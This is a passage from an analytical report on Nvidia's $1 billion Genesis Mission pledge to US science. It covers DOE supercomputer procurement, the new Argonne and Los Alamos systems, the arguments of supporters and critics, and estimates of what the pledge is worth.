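Nvidia's absence was partly due to policy. In the joint purchases, DOE wanted Oak Ridge and Argonne to have different designs, so that a failure of one would not leave both without a working machine. This helped when Argonne's Aurora was delayed. Argonne ordered the first version in 2015 for delivery in 2018, but Intel dropped the chip it depended on, and the exascale replacement was also years late. Oak Ridge meanwhile had Summit, so DOE's scientists still had a leading machine.

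The policy doesn't explain why AMD won twice. Cray was the main contractor at both sites and AMD could supply both kinds of processor, which may have made its offer attractive. AMD's wins meant that Oak Ridge and Livermore had to adapt many codes their staff had written for Nvidia's GPUs.

Nvidia continued to supply chips for smaller machines at the laboratories. Argonne used Polaris, with 2,240 Nvidia GPUs, to prepare codes while it waited for Aurora. At Los Alamos, Venado opened in 2024 with chips that combine an Nvidia GPU and an Nvidia CPU. Nvidia's work with the laboratories was therefore continuous over the more than two decades claimed, but for several years it was a secondary supplier for DOE's most powerful machines.

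Nvidia still faces competition. Morgan (2026), in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, judged the two companies level in June 2026. Argonne runs a test centre for less common AI hardware, including four very large chips from Cerebras, according to ALCF's *New Systems*.

### The seven systems of October 2025

Nvidia returned on 28 October 2025, when it announced seven new systems at two laboratories (NVIDIA, 2025). Five are for Argonne (Equinox, Solstice, Tara, Minerva and Janus) and two for Los Alamos (Mission and Vision). The agreement on the Genesis Mission followed in December.

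Argonne's three smaller systems, Minerva, Tara and Janus, are separate from the Oracle deal. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* describes Minerva and Tara as machines for inference, which means running trained models rather than training new ones. Tara is also meant to work with Argonne's exascale computing. Janus is for training people to use AI and supercomputers. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which bought Cray in 2019, helped build Janus, and the technology firm World Wide Technology worked on Minerva.

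Equinox and Solstice are much larger. Nvidia says they will together deliver 2,200 exaflops of "AI performance". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* reports that this figure is for four-bit arithmetic. Frontier's exaflop is in 64-bit arithmetic, so the figure doesn't mean the new machines will be about two thousand times as fast. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, which is often enough inside a neural network but useless for most of a conventional simulation.

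The gap between AI and double-precision performance is also very large on Nvidia's newest hardware. *Nvidia Vera Rubin delivers supercomputers for science* (Davison, 2026) reports that a system of up to 144 GPUs on the Vera Rubin platform, the generation after Blackwell, offers more than 7 exaflops for AI but 5 petaflops in double precision, a ratio of about 1,400 to 1. The double-precision figure is still about 35 teraflops per GPU, some 26 times that of a Titan GPU, so the chips have improved a great deal for simulation as well.

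### Where the unfinished machines stand

**Doudna**, a supercomputer for Berkeley Lab, seems to be late. In May 2025 DOE announced a contract with Dell for the machine, which was due in 2026 with Vera Rubin chips (Berkeley Lab, *DOE Announces New Supercomputer Powered by Dell and NVIDIA*, 2025). It is named after Jennifer Doudna, the Berkeley biochemist who shared a Nobel Prize for work on gene editing. By March 2026 the laboratory had received only Cech, a small early system with 144 of the older Blackwell GPUs. Staff are using Cech to rehearse delivery, installation and software setup for the full machine (Berkeley Lab, 2026). Nvidia still described Doudna as a future machine in June, and there is no clear sign that it has opened since.

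Doudna's planned uses range from drug discovery to fusion and astronomy. A dedicated network will connect Doudna directly to DOE's scientific instruments, so researchers can analyse data while an experiment is running. They could then change the experiment the same day instead of finding a problem weeks later.

Mission and Vision are further off but seem close to their original schedule. In October 2025 Nvidia expected Mission to be running in late 2027. In July 2026 NNSA, the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency, expected to fully deploy the two systems in 2027 and 2028, according to the department's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026). A first server with Nvidia's new Vera CPU was due at Los Alamos that summer for testing. Mission will run classified applications, and Vision will take over from Venado for unclassified research in fields such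 as materials and nuclear energy.

Los Alamos has also ordered an eighth system, Veritas, which Nvidia announced in June 2026. Davison reports that it will run AI agents for scientific research. HPE will build Veritas, as well as Mission and Vision.

NVIDIA (2025) said when it announced the Oracle deal that **Equinox** would be available in the first half of 2026, but it is unclear whether the machine met that date. In November 2026, Amir (2026) reported in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* that AMD's Lux, at Oak Ridge, was live and called it the first Genesis Mission supercomputer. If the Genesis Mission label includes the Argonne machines, Equinox was not yet running, but the label may cover only some of DOE's new systems.

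Solstice has no published completion date. Tom's Hardware reports that it will need 200 megawatts of power, more than twenty times as much as Titan. Building the large new electricity supply this requires could alone take years. In October 2026 Nvidia was still describing its work on DOE's largest supercomputer as in progress.

### Who pays at Argonne, and who may use the machines

Until 2025, the Department of Energy (DOE) paid companies for machines and research, and the government decided who could use the machines. At Argonne, DOE is trying a different arrangement, which its *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) describes as "shared investments and shared computing power between government and industry".

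The partnership has three phases. First, Oracle, a cloud provider, gives DOE's researchers time on Nvidia GPUs it already has. Equinox follows, and then Solstice. Nvidia says Solstice will include "industry investments and use cases", so companies will apparently help pay for it and get some of its computing time.

DOE and its partners did not say in the announcements who would own the machines, what they would cost, or how much computing time would go to companies. These omissions matter more than they would for an ordinary purchase. If DOE owned Solstice and companies rented a small part of it, the machine would resemble Summit with a few paying users. If Oracle owned it and DOE received a minority share, it would be closer to a commercial data centre on federal land.

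Companies seem likely to own the Argonne machines. The best hint is AMD's deal with DOE, announced a day earlier. Reuters reported, citing a DOE official, that the department would host AMD's machines, the companies would supply the equipment and capital, and both sides would share the computing power. The Argonne deal uses much the same language and also includes Oracle. But this is an inference, and the terms for Equinox and Solstice could differ from each other.

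On the public side, access should be fairly broad. Argonne says that scientists "from Argonne and across the country" will be able to use the new AI resources, and its director, Paul Kearns, spoke of preparing thousands of researchers. They are to use Nvidia's software to train large AI models for open science and connect the models to instruments such as Argonne's X-ray source. Argonne has long divided time on its machines among outside scientists, but it has not explained who will get priority when a company and a university both want to use Solstice.

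### How DOE chose its partners

DOE normally buys its largest computers through a competition. For Summit and Sierra, the laboratories published their requirements in January 2014 and companies submitted bids. DOE announced the winners that November, and Summit opened in 2018. The Argonne announcements mention no such competition and promise Equinox within about eight months.

Without competing bids, outsiders can't easily judge whether the government got good terms. Judging is harder when the payment is a share of the machine, because there may be no purchase price to compare. DOE defends the arrangement by pointing to its speed. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the partnership a "common sense approach" that was bringing new capacity online faster than ever before.

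AMD's case offers some evidence for this. Lux, the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal, entered the TOP500 at number 14 in November 2026 (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*), about a year after the announcement. AMD had hoped to deploy it early in 2026, so it was probably late, but a conventional purchase would have taken several years.

The new model accounts for only part of the time saved. Lux uses GPUs that AMD was already selling when the deal was announced, and Equinox and Solstice are to use Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, which were also already on sale. DOE ordered Summit and Doudna before their chips existed, so it had to wait for Summit and is waiting for Doudna. It could probably have saved much of that time by holding a quick competition for existing hardware.

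The AMD deal at least addresses the narrower worry that DOE was simply favouring Nvidia, because DOE made similar arrangements with the two main rivals in the same week.

### What each side gained

The laboratories got much more computing per unit of electricity and some influence over the chips, which may matter more now that AI companies are far larger customers. Galen Shipman, who designs advanced systems at Los Alamos, says work with Nvidia and its partners on "unmet needs", such as moving data quickly in and out of memory, has significantly improved performance on the laboratory's hardest problems. NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, expects the new machines to cut the time for discoveries "from months to minutes". That seems optimistic, because a faster computer shortens only the part of a project that runs on it.

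Nvidia's direct income from this work was modest. Summit and Sierra contained about 45,000 of its GPUs, but the $325 million price of the two machines also covered everything else in them. Even if Nvidia had received half, that would have been less than 2% of its $9.7 billion revenue for its 2018 financial year.

The indirect benefits were probably larger. Titan and Summit showed other buyers that GPUs could run some of the world's most demanding science. Laboratory specialists found weaknesses in the chips and rewrote important codes to run on GPUs, and a generation of researchers learned to use Nvidia's software. Nvidia's work with the laboratories now extends beyond supercomputers. Constantin reports that Nvidia's quantum software reduced the effort of designing hardware at Fermilab.

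Solstice would greatly expand the exchange. Its 100,000 GPUs would outnumber the combined total of about 71,000 in Titan, Summit, Sierra and Perlmutter. If companies pay for much of it, Nvidia and Oracle will have a large machine at a federal laboratory, close to DOE's data and scientists, with part of its computing time available for commercial work.

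## The case for the pledge and the cases against it

Published criticism of Nvidia's pledge itself is hard to find. The closest is a sentence in *英伟达、AMD、OpenAI等巨头承诺24亿美元，特朗普政府借AI推动联邦科研* (2026), which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 published within a day of the summit. The site observed that the large cloud providers' computing was already scarce and expensive, and that it was unclear how the companies would set aside what they had promised researchers. This doubt applies to all eleven company pledges, including Nvidia's.

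Most of the debate began before Nvidia's $1 billion pledge and is about broader issues. Scientists, Democratic members of Congress and advocacy groups criticised the administration's science programme in July and August 2026. Scholars who study corporate influence on research had worked out their argument years earlier. None of these people was talking about the pledge, so applying their arguments to it takes some inference, more for some arguments than for others.

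### The July report and its reception

Much of the criticism from 2026 is a response to *Science: A New Golden Age* (Kratsios, 2026), which proposed to Trump that the government reorganise how it supports research. The October summit took its name from this report. Kratsios modelled the report on Vannevar Bush's *Science: The Endless Frontier*, published in 1945. Bush, who ran American military research during the Second World War, argued for federal funding of basic research, which aims to understand something without a particular use in mind.

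Kratsios argues that research funding has grown for decades while discovery has slowed. He blames cautious review panels and paperwork, which he says takes up nearly half of researchers' working hours. He wants agencies to put individual scientists ahead of "legacy institutions", try quicker and riskier kinds of grant, set national goals and prepare for AI. His proposals include a "golden ticket" that would let a single reviewer champion an unusual application without the panel's consensus.

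Agencies had 90 days to submit a plan for carrying out the report's priorities, according to the White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026). That put the deadline around 19 October, soon after the summit.

Much of the reaction to the White House report was hostile. Ars Technica's *White House report says Trump can usher in a "new golden age"* (2026) described the report as unexpected from an administration that had proposed "crippling" cuts to research. In Physics World's *Critics deride US administration’s ‘golden age of science’ report*, Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy expert at the University of Michigan, said Kratsios and Trump clearly wanted to destroy universities. Neal Lane, who directed NSF in the 1990s, objected to the report's dismissive treatment of peer review. Eos, the American Geophysical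 Union's magazine, quoted Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists as saying that the administration was weakening scientific independence in favour of political appointees.

Parthasarathy's reading seems to overstate what the text says, since Kratsios writes that universities "remain essential" and that federal funding of basic research has "rightly grown". But she and others were judging the report together with the administration's budgets and grant cancellations. Some of the report's ideas also have support among scientists. Eos notes that Marcia McNutt, the former president of the National Academy of Sciences, made largely similar recommendations in June, urging scientists to understand industry's needs better and to use AI to work more efficiently.

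### The supporters' argument

Huang, Kratsios and Gil, the Genesis Mission's director, have each given part of the case for company partnerships. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. AI can greatly speed up scientific discovery.
2. Most researchers, especially those at universities, lack the computing that the most capable AI needs.
3. A few companies have this computing, and the engineers to run it, on a scale that no university can match.
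4. Partnerships can give researchers access to what the companies have.
5. Discoveries turn into industries and jobs more readily when companies take part in the research.
6. So a company that offers its computing to researchers helps both science and the economy.

To support the first premise, Kratsios cites AI systems that predict the structure of proteins, help control the plasma in fusion experiments and prove new theorems. He expects more such advances because a scientist can read only a small fraction of the papers in even a narrow field, whereas an AI system can search the whole literature, including neighbouring fields where useful connections may lie. It can also choose the next measurement while an experiment is running. Huang called science AI's "greatest frontier" when Nvidia announced its Argonne supercomputers, according to DBTA's *NVIDIA and Oracle Collaborate on US Department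 of Energy's Largest AI Supercomputer*.

Gil's version, which the Department of Energy published with the Phase II awards, is more modest and easier to defend. He presents computing as one ingredient among several, so his case doesn't depend on computing achieving much by itself.

The second and third premises lead to what may be the best argument for giving computing to universities in particular. Kratsios writes that the companies training the leading AI models have supercomputers worth tens of billions of dollars and can spend tens of millions to recruit top engineers. But academics do important work that companies have less reason to do, such as developing the algorithms that later generations of AI will need. He argues that without large enough machines for academics, this work will decline and the country's lead in AI will rest on a narrower base. On this view, the pledge would be useful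 even if university laboratories never beat companies to a discovery, as long as it kept different lines of research going.

The fifth premise depends on Kratsios's view that research now goes back and forth between basic science, its uses and commercial products. He contrasts this with the "linear model", in which universities do basic research, others find uses for it, and companies develop products at the end. Corporate laboratories produced both the transistor and the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. If he is right, a chip company can contribute to basic science as well as sell equipment to the people who do it.

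Kratsios also points out that American companies spend around $700 billion a year on research and development, more than three times as much as the government and higher education combined. On this view, public science would be foolish to ignore the country's largest source of research capacity. But he acknowledges that companies have historically spent most of this money on late-stage product development, although their spending on basic research has grown quickly.

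The argument depends heavily on its fourth premise, about which Nvidia has given the least detail. "Access" could mean a guaranteed share of a machine for five years, or credits that a researcher can use only when a provider has GPUs to spare. 凤凰网's doubt is about exactly this ambiguity. Kratsios himself says that keeping companies' capabilities in contact with public science will need "carefully crafted structures", so the supporters' case depends on terms that Nvidia has not published.

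Kratsios also acknowledges limits to what AI can do. Particle physicists have many theories but lack the experimental data to choose between them, and intelligence can't replace that data. AI also can't make cells divide faster, and equipment takes time to build. He warns that AI could make each scientist seem more productive while science as a whole gets worse, because researchers can generate papers much faster than anyone can check them. He compares this to American forestry, where putting out every small fire let dead wood build up until fires were much harder to contain.

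A supporter can accept these points and still welcome the pledge as one of several things research needs. But the same points make Huang's promise to accelerate breakthroughs less certain in fields where scientists are waiting for data, equipment or reviewers.

### What the Federation of American Scientists would add

The Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit policy organisation, conditionally accepts much of the supporters' case. Its *What Does it Take to Deliver a New Golden Age?* (2026), by Jacob Robertson and Cate Young, calls the July report "timely" and "constructive" but argues that the report's success depends on what agencies can carry out.

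Their main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which relied on data that scientists had collected and organised over decades. Many fields have no comparable data. The Federation therefore recommends that the government pay for datasets that AI can use, set up benchmarks and evaluation standards, and train people who understand both AI and a scientific field. It also wants agencies to test whether adding AI to research helps.

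Robertson and Young wrote about the government's programme in July, but the conditions also apply to Nvidia's pledge. A protein chemist with a large public database could use more GPUs almost immediately, but a researcher whose field keeps its results in scattered notebooks might first need to pay someone for two years to compile them, which computing access would not fund.

Kratsios agrees about the data, calling much of the country's most valuable scientific data inaccessible or poorly organised, and says the Genesis Mission will create funding to fix this. The Federation and the supporters disagree less about the aim than about how ready most fields are and whether the government will do its part. The Federation notes, for example, that a proposed White House rule would stop federal grants from covering publication costs without prior approval, while the administration is calling for more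 transparent science.

### The argument from public research funding

Defenders of public funding are mainly concerned with what is happening to research while the government makes its announcements. Riddle (2026), in *Trump officials herald a 'golden age' of science*, reported critics' view that the July programme was a distraction and the Democrats' charge that it masked damage to American science. Their argument can be set out as follows:

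1. Exploratory research needs public money, because companies have little reason to fund work whose benefits are slow or widely shared.
2. The administration is damaging the system that provides this money.
3. Announcements of a new golden age draw attention away from the damage, or make it look like renewal.
4. Congress and the public are less likely to repair damage that they don't notice.
5. So such announcements can harm science even if everything they promise is real.

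The two sides partly agree on the first premise. Parthasarathy says industry won't fund basic research, and Kratsios also writes that some valuable research will never attract private capital. But he thinks companies now do more basic research than they used to, so the two disagree about how much companies leave unfunded.

On the second premise, Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic representative from California, told Kratsios at a 22 July hearing that new initiatives "mean nothing" when agencies cancel grants midway and delay awards for months after proposals pass review, Eos reported. She also accused the administration of blacklisting universities. Critics add that the proposed 2027 budget would cut NSF's funding by more than half.

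*America's compact between science and politics is broken* (Rogers, 2026) describes the loss of one project, AXIS, an X-ray telescope for studying the first black holes. A group including Christopher Reynolds, an astronomer at the University of Maryland, had spent almost ten years planning it. In 2025 NASA encouraged staff to leave, and the team lost 20 people, including the lead project manager and the engineer designing the heaters to keep the mirror at a constant temperature. NASA also moved engineers to projects that the president's budget would fund, before Congress had voted on it. After a government shutdown, the team had two weeks to cut its costs. It could not, and the project ended. Free GPUs would have done little to make up for the lost staff.

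Supporters would describe at least some of what critics call damage as reform. If decades of rising budgets have not produced more discoveries, as Kratsios argues, then protecting the existing system isn't obviously the right goal. That may be a reason to change how agencies award new grants, but it is a much weaker reason to cancel grants halfway through, when the government has already paid for part of the work and may get nothing for it.

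The third premise seems the weakest. Attention is hard to measure, and the July report may have drawn some attention to the proposed cuts, since Lofgren made her complaint at the hearing where Kratsios presented his recommendations. Many journalists also covered the report and the cuts together.

Lane expects the administration to use the report as a rationale for further cuts to research agencies. Cole Donovan, a former OSTP official who now works for the advocacy group Stand Up for Science, similarly reports in *OSTP Vision for Science is a ‘Golden Age’ for Corporations* (2026) that officials say business and philanthropy can fill the gaps. He thinks this is extremely unlikely. If he and Lane are right, company pledges could do harm by making cuts easier to defend, even if nobody is distracted from the cuts. This would apply to Nvidia's pledge if officials or members of Congress cited it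 as a reason to spend less.

Another problem, Donovan writes, is that DOE is paying for the Genesis Mission by redirecting money from its existing science programmes. He says scientists have told him they must now justify every project in the mission's terms. The executive order provided no new money, which fits his account. If he is right, a physicist might gain computing through a company partnership but lose the funding for the instrument that would have produced the data.

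None of this depends on Nvidia having done anything wrong. The company doesn't set the federal budget, and declining to help researchers would not restore anyone's grant. But Nvidia lent its name to the administration's account of a golden age, and both benefited from the publicity. At the summit, Trump presented the National Medal of Science to Huang, Lisa Su of AMD, Google co-founder Sergey Brin and Elon Musk, according to AIP's *The Week of Oct 12, 2026* (2026). Nvidia, AMD and Google account for $1.65 billion of the $2.4 billion that companies pledged that day. The timing is not evidence that anyone traded a medal for a pledge, but it is easy to see why a critic of the cuts would dislike the ceremony.

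### The argument from corporate influence

Scholars of corporate influence would be interested in the gift even if federal budgets were rising. They ask what a company gets when it gives researchers its own product. Their general argument, applied to a supplier like Nvidia, would be:

1. Researchers who receive a product free learn to use it and build their work on it.
2. Changing to a rival's product then costs time and money, so they tend to stay with the first supplier when the free supply ends.
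3. Researchers choose questions that their tools can answer, so free AI computing draws them toward questions that suit it.
4. People who depend on a company for their tools have a reason not to criticise it.
5. So a supplier that gives away its product builds its market and shapes what scientists study, even if it means well and attaches no conditions.

Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute and later became president of the Signal Foundation, made an influential version of this argument in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021). She argued that recent progress in AI relied on data and computing that a few large technology companies controlled, so academics who wanted to work at the forefront came to depend on those companies. She compared this with the US military's influence over university science during the Cold War.

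AI Now, a research institute that studies the power of the technology industry, applied similar reasoning to free computing for academics. In *Democratize AI?* (2021), it and the research organisation Data & Society criticised plans for a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers shared computing and data. They argued that the resource, which its backers presented as a way to spread access to AI, would probably run on the largest companies' infrastructure and so strengthen those companies. This is probably the closest precedent for criticising Nvidia's pledge, which also offers academics computing from a dominant supplier.

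Kratsios emphasises that companies have most of the computing power, data and skilled people, and concludes that academics need access to what companies have. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson started from the same facts in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), but they worried more that companies' commercial interests would set the direction of the field, leaving fewer alternatives designed for the public interest. Both conclusions could be right, because access to a company's machines might let a university do more research and also make that research more like the company's.

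These writers were mostly concerned with companies that run cloud services and develop AI models. Nvidia's influence would come more from its chips and the software that researchers write for them. Nvidia has been open about wanting a central position. It says it joined the Genesis Mission to keep American AI "both the leader and the standard" around the world. Supporters will see this as a national aim, while critics will point out that others have to conform to a standard.

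Kratsios recognises the same mechanism in the market for scientific instruments. He complains that manufacturers use proprietary data formats that lock researchers into one company's products, and that scientists spend months getting different instruments to communicate. He wants the national laboratories to use their buying power to demand open interfaces. The same reasoning seems to apply to GPUs.

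Supporters have several replies. DOE has promised "architecture-agnostic" work from its partners, who include Nvidia's smaller competitors Cerebras and Groq, according to insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025). That promise predates the pledge, though, and may not cover computing that Nvidia gives directly to universities. AMD's own $500 million pledge should give some researchers a choice. Oak Ridge also managed to move from Nvidia's chips to AMD's for Frontier, though it took a lot of work.

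Another reply is that many scientists who use AI already rely on Nvidia. If the pledge only saves them money on GPUs they would have rented anyway, it hardly changes their dependence. The pledge matters more for researchers who have not yet chosen a system, such as doctoral students, and for universities building their first AI cluster.

The third premise has some recent support from outside academia. 虎嗅网's *白宫授予马斯克、黄仁勋等科技领袖国家奖章，推动“科学新黄金时代”公私合作科研计划* (2026), published hours before Nvidia's announcement, warns that company money tends to go to fields with quick commercial returns, and that pure mathematics and theoretical physics may lose out. One Phase II award is a partial counterexample, since it went to an MIT-led project in theoretical particle physics. But that project relies on very large supercomputer calculations, which suggests that basic research can do well in a programme like this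 when it needs a lot of computing. That is close to what critics of corporate influence would predict.

虎嗅网 also raises a concern about data. It reports that companies will have several months of exclusive access to data from the $1.8 billion virtual biology project, which they could use to train commercial models and apply for patents. It says these companies are contributing $300 million, while federal agencies are supplying more than $1 billion in resources and datasets. Nvidia's three stated uses for its pledge do not include such an arrangement, but the company has invited scientists to collaborate with it and has not explained who would control the results.

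Donovan partly agrees with these critics, but his claim is harder to apply to the pledge. He sees the July report as a justification for moving public resources to large AI companies. A gift from Nvidia to a university moves resources the other way, at least at first. It would fit his account only if the free computing led the university, or the agencies funding it, to spend more with Nvidia later.

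### Where the positions part

The three arguments are more compatible than the tone of the debate suggests. Someone could think that AI speeds up research, that the administration is damaging American science and that Nvidia will gain customers from its generosity, all at once. Whether the pledge is good for science on balance then depends on four questions:

1. What is the pledge worth? If most of the $1 billion is computing that Nvidia values at its own prices, researchers may gain much less than the headline suggests, and Nvidia may give up less.
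2. Is computing what research lacks? The supporters' case is strong in fields where scientists have good data and are waiting for machines, and weak where they are waiting for data, staff or instruments.
3. Does company money offset federal cuts? If it pays for different things, or is much smaller, then officials cannot reasonably use it to defend the cuts.
4. Does research come to depend on one supplier? This turns on how hard it is for scientists to change systems, and on whether the source of their computing affects what they choose to study.

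## What the $1 billion consists of and what it is worth

Edwards reports that the White House counts Nvidia's whole $1 billion as tools and compute credits. Nvidia lists three uses for the $1 billion, and the two accounts agree only if its quantum investment and its support for cloud providers also consist of tools and credits. Credits would be an odd way to support cloud providers, since they rent out computing themselves.

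A third description appeared in December, in an Nvidia blog post featuring Ian Buck, the vice president in charge of its data-centre computing. EconoTimes's report on the post describes the commitment as computing resources, staff and expertise. It includes employees' time, which the White House left out, but does not mention cash or shares. In October, 财联社 also described the $1 billion as "resources". The three descriptions suggest that most of the pledge is in kind, perhaps with some money in the quantum part.

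The December report also says that Nvidia made the commitment in July. That is probably a mistake, since DOE put the combined commitments of all its partners at just over $800 million that month. But Nvidia may have promised a smaller amount in July and included it in the October figure. The programme's new total also suggests that the July and October figures overlap. Nvidia says 70 partners have committed $2.5 billion, but July's $800 million and October's $2.4 billion add up to $3.2 billion. Unless Nvidia's total leaves something out, the October pledges seem to include most of the July money, so some of what companies announced at the summit was not new.

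### What could count for universities and cloud providers

Nvidia could give universities grants, servers, time on rented machines, software licences or help from its engineers. One precedent is a 2025 project in which Nvidia and NSF backed the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, to build open AI models trained on scientific data and literature. According to Nextgov's *NVIDIA, NSF join forces with nonprofit to bring AI to scientific research* (2025), Nvidia would provide servers and software in addition to $77 million. That would mean Nvidia has given science money as well as equipment, but companies often state the value of donated equipment in dollars, so the $77 million may include the servers.

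Staff time could be a large item. Buck says Nvidia is involved in more than 170 first-phase Genesis Mission projects and in all 14 second-phase "challenges" (DOE announced 12 Phase II awards in October, and it is unclear what the other two are). If an engineer costs Nvidia $400,000 a year, which is only a guess, a hundred of them would account for $200 million over five years, a fifth of the pledge. Their work could be some of the most useful help on offer, because adapting a single large scientific code for Titan took one to three person-years. It would also leave the laboratories with more software tuned for Nvidia's chips.

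Microsoft's *Powering America's Genesis Mission* (2026) gives a fuller description of that company's own commitment. It lists credits for the Azure cloud, technical support, a team that helps laboratories put AI projects into practice, and joint research in which the two sides agree on who owns the results. The main components are the same as in Nvidia's December description, but Microsoft's list is specific enough for a laboratory to tell roughly what to ask for.

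Support for cloud providers is the vaguest of the three uses and the most likely to earn Nvidia a return. It could mean discounts on GPUs, engineering help, loan guarantees, or buying a provider's shares or computing time. Nvidia already does some of this on a much larger scale. In September 2025 it agreed to buy any capacity that CoreWeave, a cloud company built on Nvidia GPUs, could not sell to others before April 2032. The order was initially worth $6.3 billion. Nvidia could offer such unsold capacity to researchers at almost no extra cost, since it would have to pay for it anyway. The wording of the pledge would allow this, though there is no sign that Nvidia plans to do it.

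Nvidia's support for a company can come with sales for Nvidia, as in a deal from August 2026. SB Energy (2026), the developer of a data-centre campus in Ohio, announced that Nvidia would invest $1.5 billion in the company and provide credit support for land, power and buildings. Nvidia will also be the exclusive supplier of AI computing infrastructure at the site, where OpenAI will be the customer. A similar arrangement with a cloud provider that serves a federal agency could count toward the $1 billion, and Nvidia might get back more than it put in.

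Gil, the mission's director, estimates that about 75% of the tokens (the units of text or data that AI models process) used by the national laboratories' 40,000 scientists and engineers will need to come from open models hosted by providers, to keep costs down. The laboratories will therefore need to rent a lot of computing, which may explain why the science pledge includes cloud providers. Helping providers supply that computing could make science cheaper and would also create customers for GPUs.

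### Why a GPU maker backs quantum computing

A quantum computer needs ordinary computers to keep it working. Its control system repeatedly measures some of the qubits in a way that reveals errors without destroying the information it is processing. A program called a decoder infers from the results which errors have probably occurred, so that the system can correct for them. In machines built from superconducting circuits, a new set of measurements arrives roughly every millionth of a second. If the decoder cannot keep up, the backlog grows and the calculation has to wait. GPUs can run decoders, simulate new designs and help with the constant tuning that qubits need.

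Nvidia sells this supporting equipment but does not make quantum processors. In October 2025 it introduced NVQLink, a system for connecting GPUs to quantum processors. NVQLink supports 17 builders of quantum processors, five makers of control equipment and nine US national laboratories, according to insideHPC's *NVIDIA GTC DC News Roundup* (2025). The builders are pursuing different kinds of qubit, and some will presumably fail, but Nvidia can sell to those that succeed without having to predict which they will be.

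It has also bought shares in some of them. In September 2025 its venture capital arm, NVentures, joined funding rounds at three US companies, Quantinuum, PsiQuantum and QuEra. More such purchases would fit the phrase "investment in American leadership in quantum computing" well. The companies could spend the cash on physicists and laboratories as well as computing. But Nvidia would own shares in return, and it would profit from its commitment if they rose in value.

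Nvidia could also count its own research toward the $1 billion. In March 2025 it announced a quantum research centre in Boston, with scientists from Harvard and MIT among its partners, and Buck says its researchers are building open AI models to help correct errors and detect qubits. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia announced what it called a breakthrough in error correction, using its Groq 3 LPX hardware, and linked this to DOE's quantum targets. DOE's competition aims for a scientifically useful, error-correcting machine by 2028, so Nvidia would have a reason to do this work even without the pledge.

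### How large the pledge is for Nvidia

Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Averaged over a 13-week quarter, $1 billion is about 19 hours of revenue or 33 hours of profit.

Nvidia has five years to deliver the pledge, which comes to $200 million a year if spread evenly. That is a little under seven hours of the company's profit, and about 1.2% of the $17.1 billion that Nvidia says it spent on research and development in its 2026 financial year. The same handout mentions a million American developers and 10,000 American start-ups in the company's existing support programmes. If programmes like these counted towards the pledge, Nvidia could meet part of it without spending new money.

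Even if $200 million is trivial for Nvidia, it could matter a great deal to the recipients. In cash, it would pay 2,000 researchers $100,000 each for a year. How much science the pledge supports therefore depends more on the form the $200 million takes than on Nvidia's wealth.

### What $100 million buys

If Nvidia pays $3 per GPU-hour for rented GPUs, $100 million buys about 33 million GPU-hours, enough to run 3,800 GPUs continuously for a year. The whole $1 billion would keep about 7,600 GPUs running for five years. That is slightly more GPUs than Perlmutter has, and presumably much newer ones, so it would be a substantial machine for university science, although less than a tenth the size of the planned Solstice. The $3 price is a round number for illustration, and actual prices vary with the chip, provider and contract length. At $6, researchers would get half as much computing time.

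A $100 million donation of servers would include 2,000 GPUs if each GPU, with its share of the server and network, has a list price of $50,000 (also an assumption). Over a five-year life they could provide 10,000 GPU-years, more than twice what the same sum buys in rented time. But the university would have to house the servers, hire people to run them and pay for electricity. The electricity alone would cost about $2.8 million a year, at two kilowatts per GPU including cooling and eight cents per kilowatt-hour.

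The cost to Nvidia varies even more. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what it sells, was about 75% in its 2025 financial year and, judging by its latest profits, seems to be still high. At that margin, servers with a list price of $100 million cost roughly $25 million to make. Giving away software costs even less. Nvidia has listed AI Enterprise, the package it provided to the Ai2 project, at $4,500 per GPU per year. At that price, a free five-year licence for 10,000 GPUs would be valued at $225 million, nearly a quarter of the pledge, but Nvidia has already written the software and would mainly have to pay for support.

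| Form of gift | What $100 million provides | Rough cost to Nvidia | Possible return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash grant | Staff, equipment or anything else the grant allows | $100 million | Goodwill, and some purchases of Nvidia products |
| Rented GPU time | 33 million GPU-hours at $3 | Up to $100 million, less if Nvidia already has to pay for the capacity | Providers buy more GPUs |
| Servers at list price | About 2,000 GPUs, without power or staff | About $25 million to make | Later upgrades and software sales |
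| Software licences | 22,000 GPU-years at $4,500 | Mainly the cost of support | Renewals when the free period ends |
| Shares in a company | Cash for the company | $100 million at first | The shares, and perhaps sales to the company |

The $25 million figure for servers is too low if Nvidia cannot make enough GPUs to meet demand. Each GPU it gives to a university is then one it can't sell to a cloud company at full price, so the gift costs it close to $100 million in lost sales. This may well be true now, since Nvidia's revenue has doubled in a year. Nvidia would lose much less by giving away older chips that its largest customers no longer want, and these could still be very useful to a chemistry department.

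If the whole pledge consisted of servers valued at list price, and Nvidia could easily make more of them, it would cost the company about $250 million, or eight hours of profit. If it were all cash, it would cost the full $1 billion before tax. Since software and existing commitments could count too, the cost might be below $250 million.

The value to researchers can also be lower than the stated price. If a laboratory receives $1 million in credits but would have spent only $200,000 of its own money on computing, the credits are worth closer to $200,000 to it. The remaining credits may still produce good research, because people find uses for free computing.

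The commitment's value also depends on when Nvidia delivers it. GPUs improve quickly, so a machine delivered in 2027 will do more for science than the same machine delivered in 2031. As computing gets cheaper, researchers will benefit if Nvidia has promised a fixed dollar value each year, but Nvidia will benefit if it has promised a fixed amount of computing valued at 2026 prices.

### Amazon's terms

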